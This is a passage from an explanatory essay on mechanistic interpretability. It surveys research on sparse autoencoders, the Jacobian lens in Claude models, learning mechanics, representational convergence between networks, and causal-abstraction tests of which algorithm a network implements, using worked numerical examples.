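The network for clock sums is tiny, and researchers knew what it was calculating before they examined its internals. With a language model, they first have to find the units in which to explain it. Individual neurons were the obvious candidates, but many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

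Many researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations, x, as a sum of a few fixed directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here b is a constant, the d's are directions, and each f measures how strongly its direction is present. Training reduces the sum of the approximation error and a penalty for using many directions at once, so most of the f's are zero for any given input. Researchers call the directions latents, and often find that one responds to a single recognisable thing. The experimenter chooses m, the number of latents.

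Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units don't divide into smaller ones). They trained eight sparse autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and also used two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

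To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If a latent only repeated what the smaller one already had, the approximation usually got worse, because the same information was counted twice. If the approximation improved, the smaller one had been missing something. The autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 that were unlike any in the one with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The error kept falling as the autoencoders grew, from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.21 and 1.14 for the two largest, so the results don't show any size at which the list of latents is complete.

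Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger set even though "blue square" adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

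To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 latents of one of the large ones. The new autoencoder had 2,304 units and used about four to describe each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of such units, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

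These results are good evidence that no single size of sparse autoencoder gives canonical units. They are weaker evidence that the large latents are merely combinations, because the breakdown accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among them. Canonical units may still exist. The penalty would make an autoencoder merge blue with square whatever the network does, so the method may be at fault. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain about this, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

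### Is there one true decomposition?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how networks produce their outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think that many researchers in the field are looking for the one correct way to divide a network into parts, which may not exist. The field's literature often refers to "true" features or to carving networks at their joints. Researchers who assume that there is only one correct division will see it as a failure when a larger autoencoder splits one latent into several. Williams and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this assumption to be true.

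Williams and colleagues compare networks to living things. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a step in a larger mechanism, then explain the firing by the opening and closing of the cell's ion channels. Both are mechanisms, and neither is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They expect different decompositions to suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. They cite causal abstraction, which relates simple high-level models of a network to detailed ones, as a method consistent with this approach.

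The comparison with biology supports accepting several levels of explanation, but not every decomposition. Biologists explain things in terms of both cells and molecules, yet they rejected vital forces. Decompositions of a network can also conflict, even at the same level. If a network represents blue and square separately, it should be possible to remove the blue and leave the square, but this should not be possible if the network has only a single unit for blue squares. The result of such a test depends on the network, even though researchers' purposes determine which question they ask.

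In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave a clear result. They suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking the levels next to it. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to faces should ask whether the rest of the population still carries the information without that neuron. One who finds a pattern across a population should ask whether a few neurons or a small circuit would be enough to produce the behaviour.

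The evidence they cite is mixed. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode the details of a task from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that individually responded to those details. In artificial networks, how selectively a unit responds is sometimes a poor guide to how much it matters. But other researchers found single units with a clear meaning, and changing those units changed what the network did.

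Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same when other things change. In language models, some circuits keep the same algorithm during training and across model sizes, even when different components carry it out. Separately trained autoencoders may find different individual features, but the features as a group occupy the same region of activation space. This stability is evidence for a higher level of explanation, but only for what the systems share. Explaining their differences, such as the weak spots of the Pizza algorithm, still requires a lower level.

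### A coarser level in a language model

A result from 2026 shows that the best level can also vary within a single network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They looked for activity that disposes a model to produce a certain word, whether or not it does so. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer at the same point in the text and later, and averaged this over a thousand prompts to obtain a matrix J. If u is the direction by which the final layer selects a word, then

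v = Jᵀu

is the direction in the earlier layer that makes the model more disposed to produce the word. They call this method the Jacobian lens. They call the combinations of a few such directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but it strongly influenced the model's answers on some tasks. In one test, the experimenters asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the experimenters replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. On fifty prompts that required a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new idea 70 per cent of the time.

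To check that the J-space mattered more than the remaining activity, the researchers used another method to find the pattern for each unstated idea, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the part outside, which made up most of the pattern, changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they also held the J-space part fixed.

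Other behaviour hardly depended on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also broke lines of text at about the right length without any sign of a character count in the J-space, and changing the directions for numbers did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear in the J-space, and the same change turned its answer from 46 into 65.

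So a description in terms of a few unspoken words explains how the model gets from webs to eight legs, but not why it ends a line where it does. To explain the line break, a researcher has to look at activity outside the J-space. Neither level of description is right for the whole network.

The title refers to a theory in neuroscience on which the brain's specialised processes share information through a common "workspace". The explanation of the legs example doesn't depend on that comparison, and Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, take no position on it. They show that the lens favours directions along which, roughly, small changes grow in a consistent way as they pass through the network. If the model also reasons with other kinds of direction, the lens may miss them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the lens works only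 with single tokens (words or parts of words) and works best only in certain layers. Gurnee and colleagues ran into the lens's limits when they found that swapping the names of small numbers seldom changed the answer. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it does so in a form that the lens can't detect.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. In his invited contribution to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he accepts that the model has a kind of working memory for intermediate steps. He is less convinced by the finer details and suspects that some will not hold in other models. The replication matters because Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's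 models.

### A mechanics of learning

All these accounts explain how a finished network works. Simon and colleagues want to explain how training produces such networks. They argue that a theory of this process is emerging, and propose to call it learning mechanics. It would predict coarse quantities, such as the average error, from the structure of the network, the data and the rule for adjusting the weights. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics.

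They present five kinds of evidence. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, and others become simpler in a limit, such as when their layers are infinitely wide. Simple empirical laws relate a network's error to its size and the amount of data, much as Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. Researchers can also separate the effects of some training settings from everything else, and they find similar behaviour in very different networks.

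A toy network with only two weights, u and v, shows what an exact solution can explain. Its output is uv times its input, and the correct output is s times the input, so training should bring the product a = uv close to s. If the weights start out equal and change in proportion to how much each change would reduce the squared error, then, in suitable units of time,

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is close to zero, it hardly changes. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. If a starts at 0.001, it reaches half of s after 3.5 units of time when s is 1, and after 1.3 when s is 3. A network made of many such pairs would therefore learn the strong patterns in its data first, each in a sudden step. This explains why a network's error might stay level for a long time and then drop, and the explanation doesn't involve features or circuits.

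Real networks are far more complicated, and Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little part in how people train them. Their programme is reductionist in one respect, because they want every assumption about a network's weights or behaviour to follow ultimately from a first-principles description of training. They also say the theory should leave out a great deal and work at "the right level of resolution". These aims are compatible for the same reason that statistical mechanics can explain pressure without tracing every molecule's path. But the right resolution for predicting a model's average error may be useless for explaining why it gave a particular answer.

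Learning mechanics could also help connect the other levels. *The Clock and the Pizza* suggests that networks may favour the Pizza algorithm if nothing in their design makes multiplication easy. A theory of training that could predict when this happens would explain why researchers find one circuit and not the other.

### Do different networks share the same units?

A more optimistic view is that networks have natural units, which we can recognise because different networks learn the same ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe one version, the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits appear across models and tasks. For example, several image networks with different designs learned similar detectors for simple features such as curves. A unit that recurs across networks is less likely to be an accident of one network or of one researcher's method.

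In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They claimed that as networks improve, their representations grow more alike, even when one network learns from images and another from text, because all of them approach a shared statistical model of reality. One way to measure this is to take a set of captioned pictures and find each picture's nearest neighbours in the image network and its caption's nearest neighbours in the text network. The more neighbours the two lists share, the more alike the representations are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to.

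Some of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. They often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so large networks have more chances to match by luck. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) shuffled the data to estimate how much similarity would appear by chance, and corrected for it. According to the summary of their results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), overall similarity then largely stopped growing with network size. Larger networks still matched more closely in which items were neighbours, but the distances between neighbours did not show the same pattern.

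Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match among layers can remove a real trend, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. The local agreement holds up in both analyses and is the better-supported claim for now.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different doubt. It compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using a measure on which identical representations score 1. The trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the networks' shared design. Among the trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input, and it was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. These results are a serious problem for the claim that networks become alike because they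 all come to understand the same world, but less of a problem for the claim that they share units for processing language.

Even strong convergence might not tell researchers which units to use. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation when researchers compare them using the Jacobian lens. A rotation keeps the distances between points but changes their coordinates. If we turn a flat map by 45 degrees, for example, a town one mile east of the centre ends up 0.71 miles east and 0.71 miles north of it. Similarly, two networks can arrange concepts in the same way even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other. This kind of convergence supports explaining networks by how concepts relate to one another, but not treating neurons as the natural units.

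### What convergence can borrow from physics

Some defenders of natural units appeal to physics. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that a gas's energy, volume and number of particles summarise everything anyone could use to predict its motion more than a short time ahead. Since this is a fact about the gas, he expects very different minds to arrive at the same summary, and he thinks this may also be true of many everyday concepts.

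Critics object that this makes reduction in physics look tidier than it is. Even thermodynamics follows from mechanics only with a coarser description and an assumption about the initial state of the gas. The limits that connect one physical theory with another are often singular, meaning that the description changes abruptly rather than gradually. If physicists use different concepts at different scales and can't derive them from the lowest level alone, it is hard to see why every capable network should converge on a single set.

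The objection counts against a single set of natural units for all purposes, but it doesn't show that the units at a given scale are arbitrary. Pressure and temperature aren't arbitrary just because an interest in pistons leads us to use them. Networks could converge at each scale even if physics were a patchwork of laws, and this convergence doesn't require a single true level of description.

The more damaging part of the objection is that most of the networks researchers have compared learned from photographs and text that people produced, mainly about things of a size and kind that people care about. We would expect such networks to develop similar units whether those units were natural for any learner or merely suited this material, so the observed convergence does little to favour the first explanation over the second. Comparisons with networks trained on very different data, such as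 the raw output of particle detectors, would be more informative, although people also designed the detectors and chose what they record.

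## How can a higher-level explanation of a neural network be tested?

Whichever units researchers choose, they can usually think of several algorithms that would give the same answers. A network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, might add x and y first and then z, or y and z first and then x. The sum is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which it does.

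*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing a higher-level explanation by changing the network's activations. The test relies on causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple model match interventions on the detailed system it describes. A researcher could instead train a small program, called a probe, to read x + y off the activations, but this would not show that the network uses x + y. The paper describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), one aim of this approach is to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with how a network works.

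### Swapping part of a calculation

The test starts with a high-level model, a short algorithm written as variables and rules for calculating them. If the hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first, the model is

S = x + y, w = z, output = S + w.

The researcher also needs an alignment map, a rule that assigns some of the network's activations to each variable and translates them into values of that variable. It plays the same role as a bridge law in Nagel's model of reduction. In the simplest case, it matches S with one group of neurons and w with another.

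She can then carry out an interchange intervention. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations aligned with S. Next she runs it on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations aligned with S with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the new activations carry 4 + 5 = 9, while z is still 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Without the swap, the network would output 6 for (1, 2, 3) and 15 for (4, 5, 6).

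She repeats this with many pairs of inputs and calculates a score, the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = number of swaps that give the predicted output / number of swaps.

If the accuracy is 1 for both S and w over every possible pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers usually test a sample of pairs and accept that the match may be approximate.

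### Which swaps separate rival algorithms?

Suppose a rival hypothesis is that the same activations hold S′ = y + z, and that the network adds x afterwards. This hypothesis also predicts 12 for the swap above, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. The swap therefore gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

If the original input is (x, y, z) and the replacement activations come from (a, b, c), the original hypothesis predicts a + b + z and the rival predicts x + b + c. These predictions are equal whenever the first and last numbers change by the same amount (a − x = c − z). Every number goes up by 3 between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), so both hypotheses make the same prediction for that pair. Taking the replacement activations from (2, 4, 7) instead distinguishes all the hypotheses in the table.

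| What the replaced activations hold | Predicted output, using (4, 5, 6) | Predicted output, using (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

If each number is equally likely to take any of ten consecutive values, the first two hypotheses agree on only 6.7 per cent of random swaps. The hypothesis that the network held x + y would then score about 0.067 if the network actually held y + z. But this false hypothesis would score 1 if the experimenter used only pairs in which every number changed by the same amount.

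Hu and colleagues point out that the effect of an intervention can fit several accounts of what a component does, so they recommend choosing interventions for which the accounts predict different results. They also warn that the rest of the network may react to the intervention. For example, when researchers disable some components of a language model, later components partly compensate.

### Finding the variables

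The alignment map is rarely just a list of neurons. For example, a layer might have two neurons with activations S + w and S − w, and the network might output the first activation. The activations are 6 and 0 for (1, 2, 3), and 15 and 3 for (4, 5, 6). Replacing the first neuron's activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (4, 5, 6) changes the output to 15, and doing the same with the second neuron leaves it at 6. Neither swap gives 12, the output expected from swapping S alone, although the layer contains S.

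The two activations add up to 2S, and their difference is 2w. If we plot the activations on a graph, S and w lie along axes at 45 degrees to the original ones. A researcher can use these new axes to change S from 3 to 9 while leaving w at 3. Converting back gives neuron activations of 12 and 6, and the output is 12.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which finds such axes automatically. A program adjusts a rotation of the activations until swaps along the new axes give the outputs that the high-level model predicts. The researcher then measures accuracy on swaps the program has not used. Automating the search makes it practical, but it also means that she fits the map to the hypothesis she is testing.

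### Testing the hypotheses on GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried this on GPT-2 Small, a language model they trained until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. At each of its twelve layers, they compared seven hypotheses about what a part of the activations held: one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three.

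Up to layer 4 of GPT-2, Pîslar and her co-authors could find x, y and z separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, x + y was only partly accurate, but it scored higher than y + z or x + z. They think it scored higher because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes y it can use x but not z.

The hypothesis that the activations held the total scored 1 at every layer, including the early ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the replaced activations carry everything that affects the answer, the network will give the answer to the second input, as the hypothesis predicts, even if it has not yet added any of the numbers. The hypothesis passes because it does not specify any intermediate steps.

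Pîslar and colleagues therefore look at how much a hypothesis explains as well as how accurate it is. They combine several algorithms, using each for the inputs it fits, and leave the remaining inputs unexplained. Demanding higher accuracy means explaining fewer inputs, so to choose the best explanation, a researcher has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a more informative one.

More informative hypotheses can fail. In a 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues studied two networks trained to judge how pairs of sentences are logically related, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One network, built on the language model BERT, judged about 88 per cent of new pairs correctly, and the other about 46 per cent. Using swaps, the researchers found that the first network partly followed an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase,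 but they found no such structure in the second.

### How many explanations pass?

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and a model's assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of networks are identifiable in the same sense. They trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and check each one.

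Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Of the several ways to calculate this, one is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These two algorithms have different intermediate steps, because when only the second input is true, "at least one is true" is true but "the first without the second" is false.

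Méloux and his co-authors looked for explanations in two ways. They first started from the network and found 85 circuits that could compute the right answers without the rest of it. They could interpret each circuit as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms passed with perfect accuracy, and together they had 159 perfect alignments with the network.

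The larger figure is the less worrying of the two, because a circuit that can compute the answer alone is not necessarily the one the whole network relies on. The 159 alignments passed a causal test, but some of them match the same algorithm with different groups of neurons. Méloux and his co-authors tested only two algorithms, and both passed, so even a researcher who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses still can't tell from this test.

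Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

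Méloux and colleagues admit that language models may behave differently, since they learn from far more varied data. But they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would. They found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. The researchers doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation that proposes a completely different algorithm.

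### When any algorithm fits any network

The small networks in that study allowed several explanations even though each variable had to match particular neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction and allowed any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task then passes the test on every network that solves the task.

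They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are, and that no layer loses information about the input. Every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It must also solve the task.

The addition example shows roughly why the theorem holds. If a layer's activations are different for every input, a complicated enough map can work out x, y and z from them, calculate y + z and present the result as a variable of the network. After a swap, the map can convert the altered variables into activations that produce the predicted answer, since such activations exist. The map then does the adding that the hypothesis attributes to the network. This would not work on the layer with two neurons, because that layer loses information. Its activations are 6 and 0 for both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), but y + z is 5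 for the first and 4 for the second, so no map could recover y + z from them.

Causal abstraction is too easy to achieve without some restriction on the maps. Oppenheim and Putnam had to exclude invented properties like "Tran" for a similar reason.

The theorem shows only that suitable maps exist, so Sutter and his co-authors tried to find some. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of items and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. The main hypothesis was that the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results. When they used rotations as maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer. With a more flexible map, itself a neural network, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most flexible map still scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

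The same study also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences about two people. After a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The hypothesis was that the model represents the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. A flexible map scored 100 per cent on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

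The likelihood ratio for a perfect score is then close to 1, so the score provides little evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers can therefore use an untrained network as a control, fitting the same kind of map to it and comparing the scores.

Flexible maps did not always succeed. The hypothesis that the first network stores the first item before working out the answer scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, roughly what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not large enough. More importantly, accuracy was low when they fitted a map to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. A map that has only memorised how to produce the right outputs should fail in this way.

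### What should restrict the maps?

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and his co-authors got close to perfect accuracy with linear maps on the names task only after the largest model had finished training, and the accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. They thought this might count in favour of linear maps but could not say exactly why. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. They advise using linear maps if there is independent reason to think that a network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

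Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that philosophers have faced this problem before. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that, on simple theories of what it is to run a program, almost any physical object runs any program if we can freely choose how to match its states to the program's. Philosophers usually responded by requiring the causal relations to match too, but the theorem shows that this requirement is not enough.

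Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result. In their view, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and if every map is permitted, it implements every algorithm. They think the notion of implementation is still useful, because someone with the right map could control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every true claim of this sort explains much. A good explanation should help researchers predict what a network will do with inputs they have not tried.

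They illustrate the point with a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If she does this by comparing each pair separately, she should also be able to do it with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or covered only a limited range of cases. Similarly, a language model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers should be able to do so in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would get such variations right.

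This is a better defence of restricted maps than an appeal to simplicity, because it connects the restriction with something researchers can check. But it doesn't show that the maps must be linear. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern and its identity in the pattern's direction. Linear maps can't properly separate the position from the identity. Geiger and colleagues knew of no similar case in a large language model trained on ordinary text, but a researcher who allows only linear maps is still assuming that the model she is studying doesn't contain one.

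### When do two networks share an explanation?

Researchers can also ask whether two networks work in the same way without first specifying how they work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every network, so researchers use a shortcut. To compare networks A and B, they make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then measure whether A's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to B's, and do the same for B. If A and B work in the same way, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is 1 in that case and 0 if the variant is always closer. If the variant is closer in 150 out of 200 comparisons, the score is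 0.5.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, and built 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. On average, networks with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43, while sorting networks compared with counting networks scored 0.01.

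They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with two names. Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a Pythia model more than ten times its size.

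The method doesn't require choosing a list of candidate algorithms, but it makes other assumptions. Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's, so they too rely on linearity. They also need to know which parts of a network don't matter for the task, and for the language models they took this from earlier studies of circuits. Even a perfect score wouldn't identify the algorithm the two networks share, because if several explanations fit one network, the same ones may fit the other.

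### Must there be only one explanation?

Méloux and his co-authors note that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Pîslar and her co-authors add that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since anyone can add useless steps to one that works. The hypothesis that does best in testing may therefore be only the best of a bad lot, which is van Fraassen's objection to inference to the best explanation.

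Some researchers think they don't need to identify a single best explanation. Méloux and his co-authors consider this view and draw a comparison with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations give the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter that another would do so equally well. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of decompositions.

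Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they are compatible. A network might calculate x + y in one place and y + z in another, and both descriptions would be true. But a pluralist can't accept both that a particular set of activations holds x + y and that the same set holds y + z, because these claims predict different results for the swap with (2, 4, 7). If researchers can't devise a swap or new input that distinguishes two such claims, they should conclude only that one or the other may be right, as Schupbach recommends for the causes of a disease.

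Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a harder case. A circuit checks whether the first pair of items matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four items in one step. These two results determine whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too. Under a suitable map, the circuit therefore counts as implementing an algorithm that compares each pair separately, although no part of the circuit compares the second pair alone. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that it implements the algorithm, but they understand why many people would deny this, since the algorithm may not reliably predict how the circuit would handle new items.

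Suppose a network answers every question of this kind correctly except one. An algorithm with that error built in would match the network perfectly, unlike the plain algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the plain algorithm may still explain more, because simpler algorithms may predict new behaviour better. But a network's errors can also show that the plain algorithm is wrong. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for unusual cases in which different algorithms would fail in different ways. For example, the Pizza algorithm gives a weaker result for 11 + 6 than for 8 + 9, and researchers can look for this difference without fitting any map.
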